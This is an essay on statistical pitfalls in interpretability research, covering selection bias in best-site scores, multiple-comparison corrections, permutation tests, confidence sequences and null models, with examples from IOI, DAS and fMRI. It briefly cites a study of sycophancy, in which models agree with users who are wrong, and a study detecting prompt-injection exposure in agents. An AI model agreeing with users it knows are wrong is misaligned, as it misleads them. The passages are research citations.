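A share makes little sense if some sites work against the behaviour. With effects of 5, 3 and −6, the total is 2 and the best site's "share" is 250%. Using absolute values keeps shares from exceeding 100%, but turns noise into apparent effects. Suppose one head has an effect of 6, and 143 inert heads have independent estimates with a standard error of 0.05. The inert heads' absolute values add up to about 5.7, so the active head's share falls from 100% to about 51%. Reporting positive and negative effects separately, with standard errors, shows which sites work against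 the behaviour and which effects could be noise.

Overlap is harder to handle. In the pattern with one active site per layer, the same feature passes through all three sites, so patching them together would still have an effect of 6, even though their separate effects add up to 18. The 33% share is therefore not the best site's share of the behaviour. For the residual stream, it is better to calculate concentration across positions within each layer. In this example, one position has 100% of the effect in every layer, and a list of those positions shows the feature's route.

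Another solution is to measure groups of sites together. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, score circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of a model's connections to all of them. They define a circuit's faithfulness as:

Faithfulness = (circuit's LD − empty circuit's LD) / (full model's LD − empty circuit's LD)

LD is the logit difference, and the empty circuit is the model with every component replaced. The size of the smallest circuit found with a faithfulness of at least 0.8 is a version of "sites needed for 80%" that takes overlap into account. It is only an upper limit, because a different choice of connections might reach 0.8 with fewer.

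Mueller and colleagues summarize the curve of faithfulness against circuit size in two ways. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so finding components that help with the task raises it. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1. A circuit that omits components opposing the right answer might have a faithfulness of 1.3, which raises the CPR but counts as an error of 0.3 in the CMD. The CMD is better for claims about everything the model does on the task, including the parts that hurt performance.

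Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show how badly separate effects can add up in the IOI circuit. They replaced the outputs of groups of attention heads in GPT-2 small with outputs from prompts containing three unrelated names:

| Heads replaced | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| The 118 other heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

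Dividing 4.75 by 3.68 would give the circuit 129% of the total effect. The other heads help the model when the circuit is intact, but once the circuit has been replaced, replacing them too raises the logit difference by 1.08. Their contribution depends on whether the circuit is intact, so it can't be described as a fixed share of the total.

Which site ranks best can depend on the direction of patching. Head 9 in layer 9, a name mover, ranked first when Vaidvanathan and colleagues restored heads one at a time in the corrupted run, with an effect of 2.58. When they corrupted heads one at a time in the clean run, its effect was only 0.29 and it ranked twelfth. The two rankings agreed much more closely when the corrupted prompt only swapped the names. A report of the best site should give the patching direction and how the prompt was corrupted, along with the score.

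### A worked case: filler-gap dependencies in a small model

Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, studied how a language model learns filler-gap dependencies from roughly as many words as an English-speaking child has encountered by age 12. The model has the same 12-layer design as GPT-2 small and was trained on about 100 million words from the BabyLM challenge.

They compared wh-questions, such as "What did the student read?", with topicalization, a rare construction in which the object comes first, as in "The book, the author read". They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to train a separate direction at each of 72 sites (12 layers by 6 token positions). Their main score, MAX ODDS, is the largest log odds ratio across layers at a given position.

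For wh-questions, this score reached 10.56 after 100 million tokens of training, with a standard deviation of 2.11. The equivalent score for topicalization was 9.79. Desai and Nair give no position for these results, but they describe the maximum as the best combination of layer and position, so the number of candidates could be 12 or 72.

Noise cannot explain a score this high. If no site had any effect, the standard error at each would have to be about 4.4 with 72 independent sites, or 6.5 with 12, to produce an expected maximum of 10.56. The earliest checkpoint also suggests that the selection bias is modest, since the maximum after 1 million tokens was only about 0.8, including any real effect. The noise could have grown during training, so the bias could exceed 0.8 at later checkpoints.

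Repeating the experiment with at least six random seeds may not reduce the bias. The regression of MAX ODDS has enough degrees of freedom for 4,560 separate maxima, so Desai and Nair appear to have taken the maximum within each run and then averaged the maxima. Each run then contributes an inflated score, and adding runs only makes the estimate of the inflated average more precise. Averaging the runs at each site before taking the maximum would reduce the noise that inflates the score.

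They also used the wh-question score at 100 million tokens to choose the batch size and number of training steps for DAS. This selection could also have inflated the headline result, but probably only slightly, because the score had levelled off around the chosen settings.

A maximum of 10.56 shows that a single direction at some site can strongly change which continuation the model prefers. The maximum is a sensible summary for a study of whether a transferable representation exists. But it is not evidence that the effect is concentrated in a few sites, although the paper calls these experiments "localization". The paper has no map of the effect across the 72 sites, and the maximum could be the same whether one site or many had strong effects.

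The transfer results have a related problem, because a direction trained on wh-questions may work best on wh-questions in one layer and on topicalization in another. Reporting a separate maximum for each construction hides this difference, just as picking the best layer for each prompt hides differences between prompts. A stricter test would choose the layer by its score on wh-questions and report transfer to topicalization at that layer.

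### Strength bands from a different average

Desai and Nair interpret scores of 3 to 6 as emerging to moderate causal structure and scores above 8 as strong. They base these bands on CausalGym, where DAS scored 3.94 on Pythia-14M and 9.95 on Pythia-6.9B. But CausalGym takes the best region in each layer and then averages over layers, whereas MAX ODDS takes the best layer. If eight layers score 2 and four score 9, the average is 4.3, in the emerging-to-moderate band, while the maximum is 9, in the strong band.

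The CausalGym scores are also averages over 29 tasks that differ widely in difficulty. On a simple filler-gap task, with pairs such as "I know that the uncle grabbed him" and "I know what the uncle grabbed", Arora and colleagues report 5.72 for Pythia-14M and 8.87 for Pythia-31M. By these bands, Pythia-31M would already have a strong mechanism for this task. A score above 8 is therefore weak evidence that the BabyLM model resembles a much larger one.

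Judging a maximum by bands meant for an average makes the mechanism seem to appear too early in training. The BabyLM model's score was about 3 after 10 million tokens and passed 8 after about 50 million, and Desai and Nair conclude that the model needs far more input than children do. A fairer comparison would put the strong effects later, so correcting the error would strengthen their conclusion.

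### Which comparisons survive

Desai and Nair applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction to all 171 pairwise comparisons among their 19 checkpoints. The correction limits false positives among those comparisons but does not adjust for choosing the best of 12 or 72 sites within each checkpoint.

Comparisons between maxima can still be sound. If two conditions have the same candidate sites, similar noise and similar patterns of true effects, the bias is about the same in both and mostly cancels. The rise from 0.8 to 10.56 is far too large to attribute plausibly to changing noise. The 1.33-point advantage of testing within a construction over transferring between constructions is also fairly convincing, although a difference in noise could explain part of it.

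The smallest of the main differences is less secure. Transfer from topicalization to wh-questions scored 0.57 higher on average than transfer in the opposite direction. If all 12 layers were equally effective and their errors were independent, reporting the best layer could produce this gap if the standard errors for the two directions differed by 0.35. It is hard to say whether this happened because the paper does not give standard errors for individual sites. The paper is also inconsistent about later training. According to the appendix text, the two directions become similar, but according to a figure caption, the difference persists and slightly increases.

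### The study they extended

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) developed the approach on larger models and seven filler-gap constructions. For their main model, Pythia-1.4B, they averaged the log odds ratio over 400 sentences at every layer and position, then took the maximum over layers at each position. They argue that the maximum is appropriate because they aim to localize a feature, and the highest value marks where the intervention is most effective. That justifies using the maximum to choose a layer, but the score at that layer can still be inflated.

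Boguraev and colleagues make their maxima more informative by keeping positions separate, publishing heatmaps of layers and positions, and testing the trained directions on two control tasks. The controls are subject–verb agreement and the choice of continuation after transitive and intransitive verbs. The filler-gap constructions scored significantly higher than both controls at every position in single-clause sentences. Selection bias probably works against this result, since it adds proportionally more to a score near zero than to a high one.

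Their main plot divides each maximum by the average maximum for the constructions used in training. This suits a study of transfer, but it sets the reference value to 1 at every position, which hides large differences in strength between positions. In the regression on the original scores, the baseline was 9.06 at the verb and 1.87 to 2.70 at the other three positions.

The verb is the last token before the word the model predicts. Anything that affects the prediction must reach that token by the final layer, so a high score there is expected for many behaviours. If Desai and Nair's highest scores also came from the verb, they would be weak evidence of where the model detects the filler or links it to the gap.

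Boguraev and colleagues kept evaluation sentences out of the training data. This prevents DAS from gaining by memorizing them, but they still chose the best layer using the same sentences on which they reported its score. For the two larger models they used 96 evaluation sentences instead of 400, which roughly doubles the standard error if scores vary as much between sentences. The maximum scores for those models are therefore likely to be more inflated, and small differences between model sizes would be hard to interpret.

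### Choosing and measuring on separate prompts

Choosing the site on one set of prompts and reporting its effect on another removes selection bias. In the example of 12 layers that each have a true effect of 5 and a standard error of 0.6, the highest-scoring layer scores about 6.0 on the prompts used to choose it. On fresh prompts it scores 5 on average, because the errors that raised its first score do not carry over.

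DAS needs three sets of prompts: one to train the directions, one to choose the layer and one to report the result. Any tuning of the training settings should use only the first two. Desai and Nair would have had enough data for this, since their templates can generate about 21,000 different pairs of wh-questions for each type of filler and many more for topicalization. The final measurement also takes little compute, because it involves only the chosen site.

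The two sets should differ in whatever the claim is meant to generalize over. Acharya and colleagues kept all examples of a word in the same part of the data, so that a probe could not succeed by memorizing the word. The private test set for IOI in *MIB* uses names and objects that are absent from the public data. If both sets came from the same template, scoring the site on the second set would remove the selection bias but not test whether the result holds for other templates.

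Some recent studies already use separate data to select a site and to evaluate it. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses among 32 layers by cross-validation within the training data, so the choice cannot bias the evaluation scores. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) uses patching to study how cues in a prompt sway a model's choice of answer. It selects the top 8 or 16 attention heads on one group of prompts and measures their joint effect on others. Random sets of 8 heads recover only 0.02 to 0.05 on average, which provides a baseline for the selected heads. The study also describes the heads in one model, Qwen-14B, as much more spread out, a difference that a single best score could have hidden.

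A maximum chosen on the test data can still be useful if the paper describes it accurately. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) reports the best layer for detecting malicious instructions in material an AI agent reads. It presents the score as the strongest signal available at any layer, not as the performance of a tested method for choosing a layer. For practical use, it recommends choosing the layer on a small separate dataset and then keeping it fixed.

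When prompts are scarce, a researcher can split them in half, choose the best site on each half, measure its effect on the other half, and average the two results. If the two halves yield different sites, the average describes the selection procedure rather than a particular site, and the disagreement is a reason not to name one layer as the location. The score on fresh prompts may also fall slightly below the true effect of the best site, because noise in the first half can lead the researcher to choose the second-best. This shortfall is small when the sites are nearly tied, which the researcher can check by measuring the full grid on the second half.

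## Setting a threshold when many sites are tested

To choose which heads matter from a heatmap of 144 attention heads, researchers set a threshold and keep the heads that pass it. A loose threshold includes heads that have no effect, while a strict one leaves out heads that do, which makes the behaviour look more localized than it is.

### The two-standard-deviation rule

To avoid judging heatmaps by eye, Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its average effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads:

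|E(s) − M| ≥ 2S

E(s) is the average effect of head s, and M and S are the mean and standard deviation of the 144 averages.

S measures how much the heads differ from one another, not how precisely the researcher knows any one head's effect. If the 144 averages follow a normal distribution, about 6.6 of them (4.55%) lie outside the limits. This is true even if no head has any effect and all the differences are noise. In that case, using four times as many prompts would halve both the noise and S, so the rule would still flag about 6.6 heads.

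The rule finds outliers, which limits how many heads it can detect. At most a quarter of any set of numbers can lie two or more standard deviations from their mean (Chebyshev's inequality), so the rule can never detect more than 36 of 144 heads. If half of the heads had an effect of 1 and the other half had none, M and S would both be 0.5 and the rule would detect nothing.

A very strong head can also make the rule miss weaker ones by increasing S. Suppose 11 heads each have an effect of 1 and the other 133 have none. The upper limit is 0.61, so the rule detects all 11. If one of the 11 had an effect of 6 instead, the limit would rise to 1.22 and the rule would detect only that head, even though the other ten would still have an effect of 1.

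With token replacement and logit difference, Zhang and Nanda detected 7 of the 13 heads in the main classes of the IOI circuit. The rule would flag about that many heads in pure noise, so the count alone is no evidence of a mechanism. It is much better evidence that all seven belonged to the circuit Wang and colleagues had already found. Seven heads picked at random from the 144 would all be among the circuit's 26 about three times in a million. But a researcher studying a new task has no known circuit to compare with. The rule also missed two of the three name mover heads, and Zhang and Nanda conclude that finding the full circuit required manual inspection and a more precise form of patching.

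### Testing every head for an effect

A significance test compares a head's average effect with the uncertainty in that average:

z = average effect / standard error

The p-value is the probability of getting a z at least as far from zero as the observed one if the head's true average effect were zero. At the usual 5% level, a head passes if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Unlike the two-standard-deviation rule, this test can pass all 144 heads or none of them.

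The 5% applies to one head chosen in advance. For a whole set of tests, *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) gives the expected number of false positives as the number of tests times the significance level, if no real effects exist. For 144 heads this is 144 × 0.05 = 7.2. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is:

1 − 0.95¹⁴⁴ = 0.9994

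If the heads' errors were perfectly correlated instead, either all 144 heads would pass or none would. The chance of any false positive would be only 5%, but the expected number of false positives would still be 7.2.

In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), Molnar, König and colleagues trained models to predict an outcome that depended on two input variables, then added as many as 998 irrelevant ones. The number of irrelevant variables that passed as important grew considerably as they added more. Correcting for the number of tests kept that growth modest, and both relevant variables still passed every time.

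### Four ways to correct for many tests

Corrections control one of two error rates. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive across all tests. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the sites that pass. A researcher who wants to name particular heads as part of a mechanism has reason to control the family-wise error rate. The false discovery rate suits a first search, where a few wrong candidates only add some follow-up work.

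1. Bonferroni. A site passes if its p-value is at most α / m, where α is the chosen error rate and m is the number of tests. For 144 heads and an α of 5%, the cutoff is 0.00035, or a z of about 3.58. This controls the family-wise rate however the sites depend on each other, but it is stricter than necessary when they are strongly correlated.
2. Holm. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with α / m, α / (m − 1), α / (m − 2) and so on, stopping at the first failure. Holm gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni under any dependence, and every site that passes Bonferroni also passes Holm.
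3. Benjamini–Hochberg. The researcher finds the largest rank k at which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα / m, and passes the k sites with the smallest p-values. This controls the false discovery rate for independent tests and for some forms of positive correlation. A stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli works under any dependence. For 144 sites it divides the cutoffs by about 5.6.
4. Permutation test on the maximum. The researcher builds a distribution for the largest z that would occur anywhere on the map if no site had an effect, and uses its 95th percentile as the cutoff. This controls the family-wise rate and takes the correlations between sites from the data.

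The table below applies the first three to ten sites at α = 5%. The other four p-values are all 0.20 or higher.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni cutoff | Holm cutoff | Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.0053 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
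| 6 | 0.040 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |

Six sites pass without a correction, one with Bonferroni, two with Holm and five with Benjamini–Hochberg. The third site misses its own Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff but still passes, because the fifth site meets its cutoff and the procedure also passes every site ranked above it.

This feature makes Benjamini–Hochberg sensitive to which sites the researcher includes. If 40 of 144 heads have overwhelming effects, the next head can pass with a p-value as high as 0.014, about 40 times the Bonferroni cutoff. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) used the procedure to test whether clusters of neurons were more important or coherent than random groups. The critical p-value was 0.025 for a 5% false discovery rate, which is possible only if at least half of the tests passed. The 5% rate applies to the whole list of sites that pass,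 so a site near the cutoff has more than a 5% chance of being a false positive.

*Talent or Luck?* (2025), a study of bias in how language models explain people's successes and failures, uses Benjamini–Hochberg correction for its main results and Holm as a stricter check, which keeps fewer of the findings. It also gives more weight to the size and consistency of effects than to p-values, which is sensible because neither correction measures effect size.

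### Running the permutation test on an effect table

Brain imaging researchers, who test thousands of locations at once, have long used permutation tests. *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging* (2002) recommends them because they need few assumptions and account for multiple comparisons, though they take extra computing time. For patching, the extra time is small because the test reuses the stored effect table without running the model again.

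If a site has no average effect and its effects are symmetric around zero, reversing their signs should make no systematic difference. The researcher can therefore:

1. choose a random half of the prompts, on average, and reverse the sign of every effect on those prompts
2. recalculate z for every site and record the largest absolute value
3. repeat this thousands of times and take the 95th percentile of the recorded values

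Reversing a prompt's whole row at once preserves the correlations between sites. If the errors of 144 heads had pairwise correlations of 0.9, the cutoff would be a z of about 2.7, compared with 3.6 for independent heads. Using z instead of the raw average keeps a few very noisy heads from setting the cutoff for all the others.

With B random reversals, the smallest possible p-value is 1 / (B + 1). Twenty reversals are enough to reach the 5% level when the test uses the maximum across heads, although thousands give a more stable cutoff. Running a separate permutation test for each head and then applying a Bonferroni correction would require at least 2,879 reversals per test.

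### Precedents from brain imaging

Researchers who use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) divide the brain into small cubes called voxels and test which ones respond to a task. A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels. Bennett, Baird and colleagues showed photographs of people in social situations to a dead salmon in a scanner for *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*. With a p-value cutoff of 0.001 and a minimum cluster of three voxels, they found apparent activity in the brain cavity and the spinal column. No voxels passed once they controlled either the false discovery rate or the family-wise error rate, even at a lenient 25%. These corrections were already standard in imaging software, but only 74% of the relevant fMRI studies published in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 used one.

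A second problem is that selecting sites by a threshold can inflate the effects that pass it. For *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) surveyed the researchers behind 55 articles about how they had calculated correlations between brain activity and personality. Of the 53 who replied, 28 had selected voxels for their high correlation with the personality measure, then reported the correlation in those same voxels. Vul and colleagues simulated this with 10 subjects and 10,000 voxels of pure noise. With so few subjects, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to pass their cutoff of p < 0.01, so any voxel they selected had to show a strong correlation.

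*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009) calls selecting and testing sites on the same data "double dipping" and argues that it can distort both the reported effects and the statistical tests. Begley reports in *Brain Imaging and (More) Voodoo, But Politer* that the study found at least one case in 57 of 134 fMRI papers from five leading journals. A simulation published by MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, shows that the distortion can spread to comparisons not directly used in the selection. The simulated region responded equally to conditions A and B, and not at all to C and D. Selecting voxels for a large difference between A and D also produced a significant difference between A and B, because voxels where noise had raised the response to A were more likely to be selected. Choosing the region with separate data removed the false difference.

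A patching study can make the same mistake if it selects heads for their effect on one type of prompt and then uses the same data to show that they matter less on another. Correcting for multiple tests doesn't prevent this. Bennett and colleagues point out that a correction limits how many false sites pass, while double dipping inflates the estimates for the sites that pass.

### How a strict threshold exaggerates localization

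Correcting for many tests can make a behaviour look more concentrated than it is. Suppose 40 of 144 heads each have a true effect of 0.5 on the logit difference, and the standard error is 0.2. Their z-values average 2.5, below the Bonferroni cutoff of 3.58, so each head has a 14% chance of passing. About 6 of the 40 will pass, with an average estimate of about 0.82, so a reader would see a few strong heads instead of many moderate ones.

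With four times as many prompts, the standard error falls to 0.1. About 37 of the 40 heads pass, and their average estimate is 0.52. The threshold is the same in both cases, but the mechanism looks much more localized in the smaller study.

*Big Correlations in Little Studies* (2009), a reply to Vul and colleagues about brain imaging, accepts that many published correlations were grossly inflated but attributes this mainly to small samples combined with strict corrections. This is compatible with Vul and colleagues' explanation, because both involve selection bias.

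A site that fails the test may still be active. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), a study of sycophancy (the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong), applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to 18 combinations of model and intervention, and 14 passed. The study attributes the four failures to limits of the experiment, such as a behaviour that was already at its maximum or an intervention on less than 1% of the heads.

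### Intervals that survive repeated checking

A list of sites that pass or fail leaves out how large each effect could be. *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, published in July 2026, provides confidence intervals for patching scores. For scores between 0 and 1 and a number of prompts n fixed in advance, the simplest version uses Hoeffding's inequality:

Half-width = √[ log(2 / δ) / (2n) ]

Here δ is the accepted chance that the interval misses the true mean. With 500 prompts and a δ of 5%, the half-width is 0.061. When a researcher scans K candidates, the paper's simplest correction gives each one an error rate of δ / K, as in the Bonferroni correction. For 144 heads, the half-width rises to 0.093. Reducing it to 0.061 again would take about 1,170 prompts.

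These intervals are valid only if the researcher looks at the result once. In practice people often check after a few hundred prompts and decide whether to continue. An ordinary 5% test checked at ten evenly spaced points has about a 19% chance of giving a false positive at one of them. The paper therefore also provides confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks. The simplest kind divides δ among all possible sample sizes, with 6δ / (π²n²) for a check after n prompts. At 500 prompts the half-widths are:

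| | One site | 144 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size fixed in advance | 0.061 | 0.093 |
| Any number of checks | 0.129 | 0.147 |

Allowing checks at any time reduces precision more here than testing 144 heads instead of one. Both losses of precision are large for a search through individual heads, many of which restore less than 10% of the behaviour.

Hoeffding intervals are wide because they allow for the worst case, in which every score is close to either 0 or 1. The paper's other method adapts to how much the scores vary. For each possible value of the true mean, it tracks the winnings of an imaginary gambler who bets that the scores will average something else. If the value is correct, the chance that the gambler ever multiplies the initial stake by 20 is at most 5%. The interval excludes every value for which the gambler has reached that multiple.

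The paper applied both methods to the clipped recovery scores of its IOI circuits. "Certify" in the table means the lower end of the confidence sequence reaches the stated level.

| Circuit | Mean recovery | Prompts to certify 0.90, Hoeffding | Prompts to certify 0.90, betting | Prompts to certify 0.95, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads | 0.964 | more than 2,000 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 heads | 0.959 | more than 2,000 | 118 | 1,545 |
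| 13 heads | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

At 2,000 prompts, the interval's half-width was about 0.070 with the Hoeffding method and 0.005 with the betting method. Even with betting, the intervals for the 3-head and 13-head circuits overlap slightly. Subtracting one circuit's score from the other's on each prompt would give a more sensitive comparison, and the framework includes a method for this.

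The three-head circuit consists of name mover heads, and its score of 0.964 shows that their outputs carry nearly all the information needed to restore the answer. The patch copies these outputs from the clean run, where earlier heads have already determined which name to copy, so the score doesn't show that IOI takes place almost entirely in three heads. A narrower interval wouldn't change this, and the paper says that its guarantees don't establish that the chosen metric captures the mechanism.

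### Knockoffs for sparse autoencoder features

Researchers have many more candidates to test when they look for features instead of heads. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) studied an SAE with 32,768 features, trained on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. The aim was to find the features associated with positive or negative sentiment in film-review sentences while keeping the false discovery rate at 10%.

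The method, called Model-X knockoffs, gives every real feature a synthetic competitor:

1. Enkhbayar ran 4,096 labelled sentences through the model and kept the 512 features with the highest average activation.
2. For each one, he generated a knockoff, an artificial feature with the same pattern of correlations but no information about the label beyond what the real features contain.
3. He trained a classifier to predict the label from all 1,024 real and artificial features, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights towards zero.
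4. He scored each feature by the absolute weight of the real version minus the absolute weight of its knockoff.

A feature that adds nothing to the prediction is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of large negative scores therefore gives an estimate of how many large positive scores are false. The cutoff is the smallest t for which:

(1 + number of scores at or below −t) / (number of scores at or above t) ≤ 0.1

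The cutoff was 0.158, and 129 features passed. For the ratio to be at most 0.1, no more than 11 features could have scored −0.158 or lower. The procedure doesn't need p-values, unlike Benjamini–Hochberg, and it remains valid when features are correlated, as long as the knockoffs reproduce those correlations correctly.

The guarantee requires that swapping any feature with its knockoff leaves the joint distribution of all the features unchanged, and that condition is hard to meet here. Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs as if the features followed a normal distribution, but SAE features are usually zero for most inputs and never negative in common designs. The feature with the third-highest score was active on only 5.2% of sentences. A normally distributed copy would look quite different from the original, so the actual false discovery rate could be above or below 10%.

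Enkhbayar suggests reporting that at most 10% of the 129 discoveries are false. Even with perfect knockoffs, the guarantee would limit only the average share of false discoveries over many repetitions, so a single list could contain more than 10%. The study used one random seed, and repeating it with new knockoffs would show how much the list changes.

Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of the features carry no relevant signal. The test can't establish this, since a feature may fail it because its effect is weak or because other features contain the same information. The results also don't cover the 98% of SAE features excluded before testing. Choosing features by activation doesn't bias the test, because the choice ignores the labels, but it may have removed rare features strongly connected to sentiment.

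The study's main limitation for localization claims is that it tests association. Enkhbayar acknowledges that a feature can help predict a label without influencing the model's output. Knockoffs could produce a shortlist of features to patch, and the patching results would need their own threshold.

### When more prompts cost almost nothing

Brain scans are expensive and noisy, whereas patching a small model takes little compute and gives the same result every time. One could therefore reasonably object that interpretability researchers don't need these corrections and should run more prompts instead. If the prompts come from templates, researchers may even be able to run every sentence the templates can generate, which leaves no sampling error for that set.

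The objection is largely correct about random error in small models. A head that changes the logit difference by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 over prompts, would reach the Bonferroni cutoff for 144 heads with about 32,000 prompts. That is fewer than a third of the 100,000 sentences on which Wang and colleagues measured GPT-2 small's performance. Even testing a million sites would raise the cutoff only from 3.58 to about 5.45, so the same effect would need 2.3 times as many prompts. Without a correction, however, a million inactive sites would produce about 50,000 false positives. The objection is also weaker for very large models, where each run takes much more compute.

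With enough prompts, almost every site becomes statistically significant. A head that receives slightly different inputs in the clean and corrupted runs will usually give slightly different outputs, so its average effect is unlikely to be exactly zero. Exceptions include token positions before the first changed word, where the two runs are identical in a model that processes text from left to right. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, two of the 18 corrected p-values were below 10⁻¹⁵. Values this small show that an effect exists, but not whether it is large enough to explain the behaviour.

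A researcher can instead decide in advance what effect size would matter, such as restoring 5% of the logit difference, and compare each head's interval with that value. An interval from 10% to 14% shows that the head matters by this standard, and one from −1% to 3% shows that it has little effect on its own. An interval from 3% to 7% is inconclusive, and testing more prompts would help narrow it. This approach can support the claim that a single site has little effect, which a nonsignificant test result cannot.

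More prompts also provide less information than they seem to if they all come from a few templates. Suppose a head's effect varies between templates with a standard deviation of 0.4 and between sentences from the same template with a standard deviation of 0.5. For T equally common templates and n prompts, the standard error for sentences from new templates of the same kind is:

√( 0.4² / T + 0.5² / n )

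| Prompts from 15 templates | Standard error if all prompts are treated as independent | Standard error for new templates |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.017 | 0.104 |
| 150,000 | 0.002 | 0.103 |

Using a hundred times as many prompts reduces the second figure by less than 1%. An effect of 0.05 would look highly significant in either dataset, but it could easily be zero or negative on a new set of templates. Writing another 15 templates would help far more than generating another million sentences. The permutation test should likewise reverse the signs of whole templates instead of single prompts.

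The choice of interventions can matter even more. In another experiment, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* compressed one layer of a digit-recognition network from 512 units to 256. It then swapped the values of random subsets of the remaining units between images and checked whether the original and compressed networks still agreed. For one compression method, they agreed 98% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped and 56% of the time when it had a 50% chance. Both estimates came from thousands of trials, so almost none of the gap is due to sampling error. The estimates differ because they measure agreement over different populations of interventions.

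Finally, zero may be the wrong baseline for an effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) found apparent links between sentiment and the activations of a language model with random weights. The paper treats these as an easy case because a correction for multiple tests would remove them. In harder cases, an effect is far larger than chance would produce, but no larger than the same method finds in a randomized network. Testing more prompts would only make such an effect more statistically significant.

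## Checking the summary against a null model

Correcting for multiple tests guards against effects that arise from a limited sample of prompts, but not against effects that the method itself creates, because those reappear on every new set of prompts. For example, a sufficiently flexible distributed alignment search (DAS) can succeed in a model that has no mechanism for the task.

Suppose DAS produces an average log odds ratio of 5 in such a model, with a standard deviation of 2 across 100 test prompts. The standard error is 0.2 and z is 25, far above the Bonferroni cutoff for even a million sites. Fresh prompts would give about 5 again. Comparing the score with zero is a mistake because DAS produces scores well above zero even when there is nothing to find.

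### Running the comparison

A null model provides a better reference value. The researcher:

1. builds a system or task that lacks the mechanism but otherwise resembles the original
2. repeats the whole analysis on it, including any training, averaging and selection of sites
3. does this B times with different random draws
4. calculates p = (1 + number of null results at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1)

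The null analysis has to repeat the selection of sites. A paper that reports the best of 72 sites should compare it with the best of 72 sites in each null model, not with a typical site. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) applied this rule to the feature whose average activation differed most between two groups of examples. The largest difference was 31.55. In 200 analyses with shuffled group labels, the largest difference averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55.

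The statistic also has to match the claim. Suppose the best site in a trained model has an effect of 6, which is 40% of the total. In 20 null models, the best site's effect never exceeds 1, but its share of the total is at least 40% in four of them. The p-value is 1/21 = 0.048 for the size of the effect and 5/21 = 0.24 for the share. This is some evidence that the site has an effect, but little evidence that the effect is unusually concentrated.

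Each null answers a different question:

| Null | What changes | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary output labels | Unrelated tokens replace the answers | Can the method produce this effect for a link the model never learned? |
| Shuffled labels | The pairing of examples and labels | Does the fitting procedure give this score without a real pattern? |
| Random weights | The network | Did training create the effect, or are the input and architecture enough? |
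| Random directions | The direction that the researcher patches | Would any direction at this site work? |
| Random circuits of equal size | The set of components | Would any set of this many components work? |

A result can pass one of these checks and fail another, so *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a study of how models explain their own answers, uses both shuffled labels and random directions. It samples the random directions to match the covariance of the activations at the site. This makes the test harder to pass, because the activations may hardly vary along a direction chosen without regard to them, and patching that direction would change almost nothing.

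### The "dog" and "give" control task

Arora and colleagues built a control task for each task in CausalGym by replacing the two answers with "dog" and "give". In a gender agreement task, "dog" replaces "he" and "give" replaces "she". The prompts still differ in the same way, but there is no reason for the model to associate that difference with these words.

They subtracted the control effect from the real effect at each site and called the result selectivity. They then aggregated it in the same way as the original scores, taking the best region in each layer and averaging over layers. The results for Pythia-6.9B, averaged over all 29 tasks, were:

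| Method | Overall score | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probing | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between class means | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS's score is almost three times probing's score before the subtraction and about two thirds of probing's score afterwards. The ranking reverses in every model with at least 160 million parameters, but DAS keeps a small lead in the three smallest models.

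These figures also imply that, at the region where DAS scored best in each layer, its effect on the control task averaged at least 9.95 − 2.48 = 7.47, enough to multiply the odds between "dog" and "give" by about 1,750. A random direction scored only 0.01, so it would have been a far weaker check.

Probing's score can rise because control effects can be negative. In this example, the best region changes after the subtraction:

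| | Real effect | Control effect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region 1 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Region 2 | 2.8 | −1.0 | 3.8 |
| Maximum | 3.0 | | 3.8 |

Subtracting the control effects can raise the overall score only if some of them are negative, because only then can a difference exceed the real effect at its site. A negative control effect means that the patch shifted the odds between "dog" and "give" in the wrong direction. This is not evidence in the method's favour, but the formula counts it as an increase in the score.

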